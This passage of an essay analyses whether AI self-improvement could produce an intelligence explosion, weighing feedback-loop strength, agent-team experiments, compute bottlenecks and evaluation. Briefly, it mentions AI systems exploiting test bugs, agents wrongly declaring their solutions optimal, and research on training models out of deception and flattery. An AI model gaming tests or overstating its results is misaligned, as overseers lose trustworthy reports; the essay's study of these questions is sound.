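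In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) uses a model that also has a threshold at 1 to make the general point that adding researchers or chips can make progress much faster without changing which side of the threshold a company is on. Finding out which side a company is on would require measuring the strength of the feedback over several generations of AI models.

Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The concern has some basis, since METR reported no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. But Cunningham and colleagues tried to test whether the acceleration would compound, and their best guess was that the feedback loop had a little over half the strength needed. I think the new evidence makes a strong enough loop noticeably more likely than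 it seemed in September, but still not the best guess.

### What is doing the improving

These measurements describe AI helping to build its successor, not one system rewriting itself. At Anthropic, engineers direct many instances of Claude and review what they produce. The instances write code and run experiments, and the company uses the results to train the next model. A model that makes training code run 52 times as fast improves the process that will make its successor, but its own weights don't change.

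This is closest to the workforce view, except that people still direct the work and do the parts that AI can't. Cotra's image of researchers in a time bubble fits it better than a country's worth of artificial scientists. Chan and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's chips could run a staff of 20 million AI workers. If each copy of today's models were worth an expert, a company with anything like that capacity should have seen its progress speed up by far more than a factor of two.

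Burtsev argues that self-improvement is a property of the whole research operation, including its people and computers, rather than of any single AI. On this account, self-improvement doesn't require fully autonomous AI. A company whose staff quickly check AI's contributions and build them into the next model can have a stronger self-improvement loop than one with fully autonomous AI researchers whose work keeps failing its tests.

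The feedback loop can also extend beyond one company, which leaves some room for the many-minds view. Suppose two companies each have an internal loop with a strength of 0.7, and each gains 0.4 from every unit of improvement at the other, through published papers, shared tools or staff who change jobs. One unit of improvement at both companies then returns 0.7 + 0.4, or 1.1, to each. Together they are above the threshold, but an evaluator who spent eleven weeks inside either company and examined only its internal loop would conclude that it was safely below. Anthropic evidently believes such transfers can be large, since it made the redactions to prevent them.

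## More researchers or better researchers

Workforce forecasts assume that if a model is no better than an ordinary researcher, the company can make up for it by running a million copies. Yudkowsky doubted that greater numbers can make up for less ability in people, as his remark about four chimpanzees shows. Defenders of the many-minds view expect numbers to help mainly when the minds differ.

### How many copies a better model is worth

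Cunningham and colleagues put the trade-off into a formula:

effective AI labour = C^γ × K

K is the number of copies, C is how capable each copy is, and γ (gamma) sets how much capability counts relative to the number of copies. If γ were 0, a copy of a better model would contribute no more than a copy of a worse one. The higher γ is, the more copies of an old model it takes to match one copy of a new one.

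One extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index counts as multiplying C by e, so it multiplies effective labour by e^γ. With γ between 0.15 and 0.3, that is equivalent to running 16 to 35 percent more copies. A company running 1,000 copies would gain as much effective labour by switching to a model that scores one point higher as by finding chips for another 160 to 350 copies of the old model.

These gains compound, so the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8 make one copy of the newer model worth between 11 and 120 copies of the older one. The 4.5 points from doubling training efficiency make each copy worth between 2 and 4 times as much. Chan and colleagues assumed a factor of exactly two in their forecast, which is at the bottom of this range.

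The evidence for γ is thin. It comes from a 2023 study by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of how far developers can reduce the compute used to train a model by using more compute to run it. Cunningham and colleagues combined that with a separate study of different tasks and models, and they describe the result as out of date.

A more recent experiment, *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), provides a rough check. It tested teams of AI agents on 30 past contests from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, and scored each team by the percentage of entrants it would have beaten. Each agent had its own graphics chip, so bigger teams also had more compute for experiments.

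| Team | Average score after 72 hours |
|---|---|
| 1 worker, Gemini 3.0 Pro | 63.5 |
| 4 workers, Gemini 3.0 Pro | 76.5 |
| 8 workers, Gemini 3.0 Pro | 76.0 |
| 8 workers, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.1 |

Going from four workers to eight added nothing, while a modest upgrade to the model added seven points. On the curve that Hambardzumyan and colleagues fitted to the older model's results, matching eight newer-model workers would take about 34 older-model workers, roughly four times as many. Under the formula, a fourfold difference corresponds to a gap of 5 to 10 index points, which seems a lot for one minor release, so γ may be higher than 0.3 for work like this. But nobody ran 34 workers, and if the newer model's score were three points lower, which is within the margin of error, the estimate would fall to about 13.

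The formula also assumes that enough copies can make up for *any* gap in ability. This is plausible for a job made up of many small pieces, but much less so for one that depends on a single idea the weaker model can't produce.

### Why scientists work in teams

Human scientists have steadily moved towards working in larger teams. Wuchty, Jones and Uzzi (2007), in *The Increasing Dominance of Teams in Production of Knowledge*, analysed about 20 million papers and 2 million patents. The average number of authors on a science or engineering paper rose from 1.9 to 3.5 over 45 years. Papers by teams also drew more citations than papers by single authors, and the gap grew over time. This is some evidence that adding researchers helps, though a paper by four people needs many more citations than a single-author paper before each of them has achieved more than they would have alone.

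One of those three authors, the economist Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones of the research equation), offered an explanation in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009). As knowledge accumulates, newcomers have more to learn before they can add to it. They respond by studying longer and specialising more narrowly, so they need colleagues who know the rest. American inventors fit this account, since over time they became older at their first patent, became less likely to switch fields, and worked in larger teams.

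If Jones is right, the human trend is weaker evidence about AI than it seems. People form teams partly because nobody can learn enough alone. A language model trained on much of the scientific literature has less of this problem, and a second copy of it adds no new knowledge.

Team size may also affect the kind of work researchers do. In *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, Wu, Wang and Evans (2019) studied more than 65 million papers, patents and software products. They counted a paper as disruptive if later papers cited it without citing the work it built on. Small teams scored as more disruptive, while large teams mostly developed existing ideas. James Evans later made the many-minds case for AI with Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (Evans and colleagues).

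Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli later challenged the measure in *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation*, pointing out that a paper with a longer reference list tends to score as less disruptive, whatever its content. If large teams cite more, part of their low score is an artefact of the measure. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because some projects need a large team only after somebody has had the main idea. Still, if large teams really are less disruptive and the same holds for AI, a million copies of an AI might work through every refinement of today's model designs without coming up with a replacement.

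### What groups of agents gain

Experimenters can rerun a scientific project with five AI agents instead of fifty while holding compute fixed, but nobody can rerun a project staffed by people that way.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of group in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. In the first, the agents worked alone and their answers were pooled. In the second, a lead agent assigned the work. In the third, all the agents talked to each other, and the fourth combined a lead agent with conversation among the agents. The experiment covered 260 combinations of model, task and organisation. Groups had the same total budget as single agents, so each member got fewer turns.

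| Task | Best kind of group, compared with one agent | Worst kind |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software bugs | −2% | −15% |
| Planning how to craft items in Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents, because one can read regulatory filings while another reads the news. Crafting items in Minecraft is harder to divide. A single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and made the item. Groups of agents assigned one member to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see, and used up their budget on messages.

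Groups also tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks where the single agent already succeeded more than about 45 percent of the time. If this held for research, it would count against the workforce view, which assumes the copies are good at their jobs. But the models date from 2025, the tasks are short, and the statistical model behind the 45 percent figure explains only about 37 percent of the variation in results. The fixed budget also makes the test harder for groups than a real intelligence explosion would be, because a company would then be adding copies without taking turns away from the ones it had.

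Groups seem to do better on longer tasks. In *Stateless Language Agents*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2026) built a system in which an "Advisor" agent reads a summary of the results so far and gives each "Worker" an experiment to run. In one task, the Workers rewrote a short program to run in as few processor cycles as possible. Zhang and colleagues held the total number of tokens fixed and tried 1, 3, 7 and 15 Workers. The final program took between 1,107 and 1,113 cycles in all four cases, but the single Worker needed 98 hours and the group of 15 needed less than 15 hours.

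So extra Workers increased only speed, which is most of what matters for an intelligence explosion. The 6.6-fold speedup from 15 Workers corresponds to a λ of about 0.7 in the research equation. Most of that speedup came from the first 7 Workers, and going from 7 to 15 cut the time by only a fifth.

Switching models improved the result more than adding Workers did. With Claude Opus 4.8 in place of GPT-5.5, three Workers reached 1,079 cycles on a quarter of the tokens. No number of GPT-5.5 Workers matched that on the full budget. Quantity came out ahead on another task, rewriting Git in a different programming language. For the same $100, Workers running on the cheaper GPT-5.4 mini scored 20.9, compared with 19.7 for GPT-5.5. Most of these results come from single runs, so small differences mean little. On one translation task, the scores for 1, 3, 7 and 15 Workers were 15, 45, 18 and 38,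 which looks like noise.

Organisation matters a great deal in these experiments. When Zhang and colleagues stopped the Advisor from giving out assignments, Workers kept duplicating each other's features, and progress over the next 100 million tokens fell by 11 to 84 percent. The Advisor used less than 0.6 percent of the tokens. In the Kaggle experiment, eight workers that couldn't see each other's results ended on 65.2, hardly better than a single worker. Sharing results raised that to 76.

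AI groups may also run into limits on communication, as human groups do. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI chief executive could more or less talk to every employee, which would remove the need for layers of managers. But in *When Agents Coordinate* (2026), a study of coding teams of up to 16 agents, each agent stayed in direct contact with about two to five others. That could reflect how people have set agents up rather than a permanent limit.

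### Whether copies are different enough

The blind spots that copies of one model share limit what a company can gain by pooling their judgements. Suppose N agents each estimate something, their errors have variance σ², and the average correlation between any two agents' errors is ρ. The variance of the group's average is then

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

As the group grows, the first term shrinks towards zero and the second stays the same. If ρ is 0.1, the average of a million copies is no more accurate than the average of ten independent agents. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) uses this formula for AI traders in financial markets, but it applies to any average.

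In experiments with small models, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, had agents vote on or debate the answers to test questions. Two agents that differed in their underlying model, instructions or tools could match or beat 16 identical ones. The paper explains this by counting the independent lines of reasoning in a group. If each new line finds a share α of the evidence still missing, K lines leave a share (1 − α)^K of the evidence undiscovered. Sixteen copies that reason alike may supply only one or two independent lines.

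This supports the many-minds view, but research is rarely a vote. If a company can test ideas reliably, it needs only one copy to be right, and the failures of the others cost it nothing but compute. Large numbers then have a guaranteed payoff. Take ten times as many independent attempts as before, and the best of the new batch will beat the best of the old one with odds of ten to one, simply because any attempt is equally likely to be the best. (The margin could still be tiny.)

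*When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) compares these odds with the progress of agents that keep working on one problem. At first the agents improved faster than repeated independent attempts would have, but later they improved more slowly, so beyond some point a company does better to start fresh copies than to let one agent continue. Zhang and colleagues saw an extreme case in a rival system, whose agents made their last improvement less than a quarter of the way through the budget, then spent most of the rest declaring their solutions optimal. This weakens the case for the single-system view, at least with current models, because a single agent that works for longer seems to get stuck.

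Fresh copies of a model help only if they try different things, and to some extent they do. In *Fork-and-Flush* (2026), eight runs of the same model on the same task, from the same starting point, finished with scores from 68 to 100. Some runs kept refining an approach that was never going to work well, while others found a better one.

The variety of approaches tends to shrink as the work goes on. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) describes agents that started with different designs but could see a shared leaderboard, and soon converged on the top-ranked design. *Beneath the Diff* (2026) tracked an automated research loop over 300 steps. The variety of algorithms it tried fell from the equivalent of about six equally common kinds to about three, but the code still looked as varied as before, so a company that checked only whether its copies were writing different code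 would have missed the change.

It isn't clear how much this narrowing hurts results. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked groups of five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 to train small models out of bad habits such as deception and flattery. The copies shared a forum and a leaderboard. The variety of a group's ideas had no relation to how well the group did. After about six hours of work on average, the copies' best methods also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced human researchers. The humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, whereas the copies' best result was picked from roughly 150. The comparison is therefore unfair as a test of talent, but it is a good example of how numbers can replace talent, since 150 tested guesses from a competent researcher can produce a better result than one untested guess from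 an expert.

These experiments show little sign of specialisation. Human specialists differ because they have spent years learning different things. The Workers in Zhang and colleagues' system were interchangeable, and the Advisor sent them in different directions. Most of the gains seem to come from searching in parallel, sharing findings and avoiding duplicate work. A company can do all this with copies of one model. Whether it could gain more by training the copies on different experience is mostly untested.

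### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. In September 2026 a group of about 10,000 agents at OpenAI proved that, under a smooth outside force, a fluid obeying these equations can reach infinite speed in a finite time. This settled one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and it took 88 hours. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives an outline of how the company organised the work:

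1. OpenAI set groups of agents to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few others. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that flows always stay smooth and others tried to prove the opposite.
2. Nearly 100 agents, working for about 50 hours, solved an easier problem about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity.
3. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution.
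4. It encouraged the groups to try different approaches. After a while it used Codex, its coding agent, to collect the most useful findings from each group and pass them around. The group that found the proof had this help.
5. When a further-trained version of the model became available partway through, OpenAI switched the agents to it.

This resembles the smaller experiments. OpenAI kept the groups apart long enough for them to diverge, then pooled what they had found. People made the big decisions about where to send the agents.

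Much less is public about what happened inside the winning group. The agents could message each other, but OpenAI doesn't mention any division into roles. Across all the work on Navier–Stokes, agents wrote about 130 billion tokens and sent 2.7 million messages. That is about one message per 48,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short book, so the agents seem to have done most of their thinking alone.

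OpenAI could afford the brute force. Its executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the tokens for all the problems OpenAI tried would cost $15 million at the public prices of GPT-6 Astra, then the company's best released model.

OpenAI reports no comparison with a smaller group or a weaker model, so the run doesn't show that the number of copies was what mattered. The run used an internal model "significantly more capable" than GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI started the project partly because that model had done so well on mathematics tests. If 10,000 copies of Astra had failed at the same problem, the new model's greater ability would explain most of the success. If 500 copies of the new model would have succeeded, then most of the 10,000 only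 saved time or contributed nothing.

Small groups also played a large part in the proof. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with several AI models, announced solutions to closely related problems 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement, and the two sides dispute the credit. Quanta Magazine reports that both efforts relied heavily on a strategy from two other mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had broken with the methods most of their field used. So two people supplied the unusual idea and thousands of agents developed it, much as Wu, Wang and Evans would have predicted. Even within OpenAI, the Euler result that led the company to concentrate on Navier–Stokes took about a hundredth as many agents as the final proof.

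## Experiments, training time and harder problems

Proving a theorem mostly takes thought, which is partly why OpenAI's agents could settle the Navier–Stokes question in 88 hours. AI research usually also requires experiments. To learn whether a new training method works, someone has to train a model with it, which takes chips and time. If a company had millions of AI researchers but no more chips than before, many of them might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

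### Whether thought can replace experiments

The amount of waiting would depend on how well careful thinking can replace running tests. Economists measure this kind of trade-off with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ (sigma). Suppose researchers become 10 percent more expensive relative to chips. If companies respond by using 20 percent more chips per researcher, σ is 2, and one input easily replaces the other. If they use only 5 percent more, σ is 0.5, because neither input is much use without the other.

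The dividing line is 1. Above it, thought and experiments are *substitutes*, and enough thought can make up for a shortage of experiments. Below it they are *complements*, and a fixed stock of chips puts a ceiling on the speed of research, however many researchers a company has. The usual formula is

F = [sK^ρ + (1 − s)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

F is the total research effort, K is compute for experiments and L is research labour, with today's amount of each set to 1. The weight s is how much compute matters relative to labour. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows. If K stays at 1, F approaches s^(1/ρ) but never passes it.

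Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, calculates these ceilings with s at one half. That value may be too low, because in a competitive market s should be close to compute's share of research spending, which Ho and Whitfill put at about two thirds. The right-hand column below uses their figure instead.

| σ | Fastest possible research, compared with today (s = ½) | The same with s = ⅔ |
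|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 0.71 (an estimate for American manufacturing) | 6 times | 3 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times | 8 times |
| 0.91 | about 1,000 times | 58 times |
| 1 or more | no ceiling | no ceiling |

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) work out how σ changes the test for an explosion. If σ is above 1, λ has to be larger than β, as in the research equation. If σ is 1, only labour's part of the work grows, so (1 − s)λ has to be larger than β. If σ is below 1, β has to be negative, so ideas would have to get easier to find as the field advanced. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because a fixed staff of human researchers would then be enough for an explosion.

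These conditions describe the long run. With σ at 0.91, research could still become dozens or hundreds of times faster before nearing the ceiling.

### Opposite answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu also tried to measure σ. They collected 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024. For each company-year, they estimated staff numbers, wages, the price of computing power and the amount used for research. They could then infer σ from how much companies swapped researchers for chips when chips got cheaper.

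The baseline calculation gave 2.58, well inside the range where an explosion is possible. Computing power had become much cheaper relative to researchers, and the companies bought so much more of it that compute's share of their spending rose. Companies behave this way when chips can do some of the work of researchers.

But researchers may need experiments on models close in size to the company's largest, and those models have grown enormously. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the calculation with the number of "near-frontier" experiments in place of raw compute. The price of one such experiment had risen faster than wages. If thought could replace these experiments, companies should have shifted their spending towards researchers, but they did the reverse. The new estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from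 zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of experiments also rises.

Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two results. The baseline uses better data, but if it were correct, taking the size of training runs into account should not have changed the answer. The calculation with experiments has a worse problem. Companies don't publish how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant, so only the number of staff varies. The result is therefore a very weak measurement, although the worry that prompted it is reasonable.

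Whitfill and Anson Ho have since argued that the field needs experiments more than further statistics of this sort. One proposal is to give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and count the useful ideas each group finds. That would measure the bottleneck directly, but a company would have to allocate chips among its researchers at random. Another is to measure how much software progress comes from better data. They also want to test whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones. A full test would cost as much as training a leading model, but a smaller version already exists.

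### Gains that appear only at scale

A group led by Ho estimated that better algorithms made language model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which algorithms were responsible. They trained small language models with one modern component removed at a time and measured how much more compute each model needed to reach the same score.

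Most components saved less than a factor of two. Together with the switch from the LSTM, an older type of network, to the transformer, they saved a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 predicted by multiplying their separate savings. Adding published estimates for improvements the researchers couldn't test, including better data, brought the total to about 76, which is still nearly 300 times too small.

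The missing factor seems to come from scale. When Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers at several sizes, the transformer's advantage grew with compute. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at reaching an easy target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one. If the trend continued up to the training budgets of 2023, even an early transformer would be about 350 times as efficient as an LSTM.

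A change in how developers use compute had a similar effect. Until 2022, they commonly spent most of their extra compute on making models bigger. Under the "Chinchilla" rule, named after a DeepMind model, they increase model size and the amount of data in equal proportion. The choice makes little difference to a small model, but by 2023 models were large enough that the new rule gave a 3.7-fold gain.

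Gundlach and colleagues could account for a total gain of about 3,360 times, and the transformer and the Chinchilla rule supplied 88 percent of it on a logarithmic scale. Much of what looks like a steady flow of discoveries may therefore be two discoveries that became more valuable every year because developers bought more chips. If compute stopped growing, that part of the progress would stop too. Estimates of the returns to research would also be too high when applied to a software explosion, because they count gains from scale as gains from research.

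The measured rate of efficiency improvement can depend heavily on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger transformers that all use the same efficient design. The series improves by about 63 percent a year when compared with LSTMs, but shows no improvement when compared with ordinary transformers, because it is always twice as efficient as they are.

This doesn't rule out an explosion on a fixed stock of chips. A company that stopped buying chips would keep every gain it had already made. If its AI researchers then found a design that beat the transformer the way the transformer beat the LSTM, it would get the whole gain at once, because its training runs would already be large. The hard part would be recognising such a design, which might look ordinary in a small test, or even worse than the one it replaces. The researchers would need large tests to identify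 it. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, says that whether improvements carry over from small models to large ones is a key crux of the debate.

The evidence has gaps. The largest model that Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and their figures for 2023 extrapolate far beyond their experiments. They acknowledge that better-tuned LSTMs might have narrowed the difference. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2 about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5 times a year. GPT-2 is a modest, fixed target, so gains of that size are hard to explain if nearly all progress depends on growing compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the argument for a compute bottleneck suggestive but its empirical support shaky, which seems right.

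### How long each round takes

Even with plenty of chips, a company has to wait for a training run to finish. The growth law leaves out this wait and treats improvement as continuous, as if every small gain immediately sped up the search for the next one. In practice, gains arrive in rounds, and Ord proved in August 2026 that this changes the conditions under which an explosion can run to infinity.

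Call the length of the nth round Tₙ, and call the capability it adds ΔAₙ. Capability reaches infinity in a finite time only if both of these conditions hold:

- The lengths T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite time.
- The gains ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … add up to infinity.

Easily meeting one condition doesn't make up for failing the other. Suppose every round takes three months and squares the AI's capability, which starts at 2 on some scale. After a year, or four rounds, it is 65,536, and after two years, or eight rounds, it is a number with 78 digits. Capability is still finite then and at any later date, because only a finite number of rounds have taken place, each with a finite gain.

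Suppose the first round takes three months and each later round takes half as long as the one before. The rounds then take 3, 1½, ¾ months and so on, which adds up to six months. Infinitely many rounds fit into that time, so capability passes every finite level by then, even if each round adds only one point.

For infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite time, the rounds also have to shorten quickly enough. If they take 3, 3/2, 3/3, 3/4 months and so on, about 30 fit into the first year and more than 1,600 into the second, but the total time still grows without limit.

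Ord thinks it very unlikely that rounds could become arbitrarily short. Suppose the first round takes three months, each later round takes half as long as the one before until they reach a minimum of one week, and every round makes the AI 10 percent more capable. At the original pace, the AI improves by 46 percent a year. After about six months, it is improving roughly 140-fold a year, and the growth rate stays at that level. Ord expects something like this pattern, with exponential growth at human speed, then acceleration, then exponential growth at machine speed that finally levels off.

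Hardly anyone expects a real quantity to become infinite, so the theorem is little help in predicting whether an explosion in the ordinary sense will happen. If a company made five years' progress in each three-month round, that would certainly be one. The theorem is more useful for showing what to measure, and Ord suggests that leading developers report their generation times.

Generation times differ enormously between ways of improving AI.

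| What the AI improves | Time for one round |
|---|---|
| The code and tools around a fixed model | seconds to hours |
| The model, by training a successor | months |
| The chips | years |
| The technology for making chips | decades |

The fastest loops probably run out of improvements first, because they don't change the underlying model. This weakens Yudkowsky's argument that an AI would do best by reinvesting tiny gains every hour, because his example assumed that the hourly gains would keep coming.

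A company might shorten the training loop instead. Eth and Davidson's report for Forethought names training time as a possible bottleneck, alongside compute for experiments. Better algorithms would help. With a fixed stock of chips, doubling the efficiency of training lets a company train an equally good model in half the time or a better one in the same time. It can't use the whole gain for both, so shorter rounds mean a smaller improvement in each round.

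### The sceptics' case

Naam thinks the self-improvement loop is 5 to 10 times too weak to sustain itself, a much bigger shortfall than Cunningham and colleagues estimate. They put the loop at a little over half the strength needed. Naam's chart of the loop cites their model, so they probably disagree about the numbers that go into the model.

In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) summarises the reasons for Naam's view. Naam argues that AI can automate only short stretches of research. Naam also argues that, because of diminishing returns, each gain in capability should produce a smaller increase in speed, and keeping up the pace takes exponentially more compute and money. Finally, Naam saw no sign that AI progress was accelerating. That was a fair reading in September, but METR's assessment of Anthropic undercut it less than six weeks later.

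The argument about money has held up better. Smith reports an analysis by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who agree that AI progress has sped up but find that each further unit of progress has cost more in research spending than the last. Faster progress therefore isn't enough to refute Naam, because a company can progress faster for a while by spending more.

In *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay on Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that AI already improves AI, but expects friction to keep progress closer to a straight line than to an exponential curve. He argues that AI agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error on a test, whereas the best researchers make many ideas work together in one model. He estimates that over 90 percent of the difficulty of refining a model after its main training run lies in the last 1 to 3 percent of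 performance, where improving results on one task easily worsens them on another.

Lambert also appeals to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If a tenth of a project has to happen in sequence, no number of workers can make the project more than ten times as fast. With 10,000 agents, the other nine tenths take almost no time, but the sequential tenth takes as long as before. In AI research, the sequential part includes waiting for an experiment's results before deciding what to try next.

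Lambert underestimated how many agents could work on one problem. In March 2026, Lambert thought it would be nearly impossible to use 10,000, partly because people can't think of enough tasks for them. Six months later, OpenAI had about that many working on Navier–Stokes. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, an AI gave out the assignments, so people no longer have to write every task themselves.

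Lambert's earlier essay, *State of play of AI progress* (Interconnects), argued that progress was too closely tied to growing compute for the self-improvement loop to sustain itself. Gundlach and colleagues' results later gave this some support. Lambert added that companies short of chips are unlikely to give AI researchers billions of dollars' worth of compute, but that depends more on managers' decisions than on a technical limit. If AI researchers started choosing experiments better than people do, a company that refused them chips would risk falling behind a rival that didn't.

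The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Smith quotes, expects AI to progress in AI research as it did in mathematics, where in about three years it went from failing at four-digit sums to solving a Millennium Prize Problem. Patel points out that researchers can check many results in both fields, and that AI already works about ten times as fast as people. But mathematics lacks the bottleneck that the sceptics emphasise, because an agent that thinks ten times as fast can finish a proof sooner but must wait just as long for a training run.

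### Getting more from the same chips

The best replies to the sceptics describe how an enormous amount of AI thinking could get more out of a limited number of experiments. Forethought's note on bottlenecks lists several ways. AI researchers could design each test more carefully, stop it as soon as the result is clear, and learn more from small models. More efficient algorithms would also allow more experiments on the same chips, because an experiment that needs half the compute can run twice as often.

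That last reply doesn't help if the scarce resource is tests on near-frontier models, which grow as algorithms improve. Davidson answers that such tests have already become much scarcer, because the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips over the past decade, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow. This would be a strong answer if steady progress in efficiency meant a steady supply of new ideas. But if Gundlach and colleagues are right, much of that progress came from using a few ideas at larger scale, so discovery could have slowed without anyone seeing it in the overall efficiency gains.

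Davidson's doubts about estimates of σ from other industries are better supported. Those studies typically cover cases where the ratio of labour to equipment changed by about a factor of two, while an explosion would change it by factors of thousands. They also measure the effect of hiring more workers rather than smarter ones. In a survey that Davidson cites, eight AI researchers gave a median guess that AI progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best. Estimates of σ also tend to be higher over longer periods, perhaps because firms need time to reorganise around whatever has become plentiful. That takes people years, but fast AIs might do it in weeks.

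Davidson concludes that σ is probably between 0.83 and 1, and gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective training compute could rise 100,000-fold within a year on a fixed stock of chips. Davidson argues that the bottleneck would make little difference early on if σ is in that range, but this looks somewhat optimistic under the formula. With a thousand times today's labour and s at 0.5, research becomes 32 times as fast if σ is 1 but only about 10 times as fast if σ is 0.83.

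Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* reaches a similar range by simulation. With compute held constant, AI progress over a year could easily be more than three times the recent pace, and might be more than ten times. The simulations don't reach thirty times the recent pace without a major change in how AI works.

Companies can also spend the revenue from better models on more chips, so a chip shortage needn't stop the loop, though it does set the pace. If chips are the bottleneck and the stock of them grows at a steady rate, the research equation gives steady exponential progress, at λ/β times the growth rate of compute. An explosion would require the stock to grow at an increasing rate, but new chips and data centres take years to build. Cunningham and colleagues add that shortages of power and capital could slow this down. Revenue is therefore a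 good reason to doubt that progress would fizzle out, but not to expect an explosion within months.

### Where the routes differ

Training time and compute for experiments limit a single self-improving AI as much as they limit a workforce of AI researchers. An AI that designs its own successor still has to wait for the training run, and it needs no fewer tests than a workforce would. It can avoid the wait only by editing the code around a frozen model.

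The parallel penalty applies only when there is more than one researcher. But a workforce can try many directions at once, which matters most when tests require few resources. If large tests are scarce, extra copies mostly add to the list of ideas waiting to be tested.

A community of developers faces a looser limit on compute than a single developer, because it can use everybody's chips. When one company publishes a failed experiment, the others don't have to repeat it. But this advantage is weaker when gains appear only at scale. A small laboratory might invent the successor to the transformer and see nothing remarkable in its results, because only a few companies have enough chips in one place to find out what the design can do.

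## Telling real improvements from false ones

A developer gains nothing from producing more changes to a model if it can't tell the good ones from the bad ones. Suppose AI researchers propose 1,000 changes and only 10 would help. A fairly good test passes 90 percent of the helpful changes and 5 percent of the others, so it approves 9 good changes and about 50 bad ones. If each good change makes the model 1 percent better and each bad one makes it half a percent worse, installing them all leaves the model about 15 percent worse.

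If a self-improvement loop accepts a change that makes the model worse, the worse model then proposes and judges the next round of changes. As a field matures, good ideas become a smaller share of proposals, so an apparent improvement is less likely to be real.

Genewein and colleagues call the general difficulty the "evaluation problem". Recursive self-improvement needs feedback that improves as fast as the AI does, and without it the process may stall or degenerate. A powerful AI soon gets everything right on a fixed test, or starts exploiting the test's bugs. People can judge the AI's work only while they can understand it and keep up with the amount. Genewein and colleagues suggest letting AI write new tests, or giving it open-ended goals such as scientific progress. But these goals give sparse feedback, so improvement would be slow and noisy.

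### A machine that demands proof

The strictest way to screen changes is to require a mathematical proof that each one helps. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a self-improving AI that works this way. The machine starts with an ordinary program for doing its job and a second program that searches for proofs. The proofs rely on axioms that describe the machine's hardware, its code, what it knows about its surroundings, and its utility function, which is a numerical definition of success. The second program searches for a new program and a proof that switching to it now gives higher expected utility than keeping the old one. When it finds both, the machine switches. The switch can replace any of the machine's code, including the proof searcher.

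The proof has to show that the new program is better than the old one and that switching now is better than waiting, because the machine could keep its old code, continue searching and find something better later. For this reason, Schmidhuber argues, the machine can't get stuck on a small improvement that blocks a larger one.

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would avoid nearly all bad changes, but it would also miss nearly all good ones, because it has to ignore any improvement whose value it can't prove. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. In practice, the machine would more often run out of time before it found a proof. Schmidhuber replies that if there is no proof that a change is useful, "humans cannot do much either". But developers adopted the transformer without any proof that it would work. *Darwin Gödel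 Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives a smaller example. A tool for running tests sounds useful for a coding agent, but it might confuse an agent used to a different setup, and the only practical way to find out is to try it.

### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

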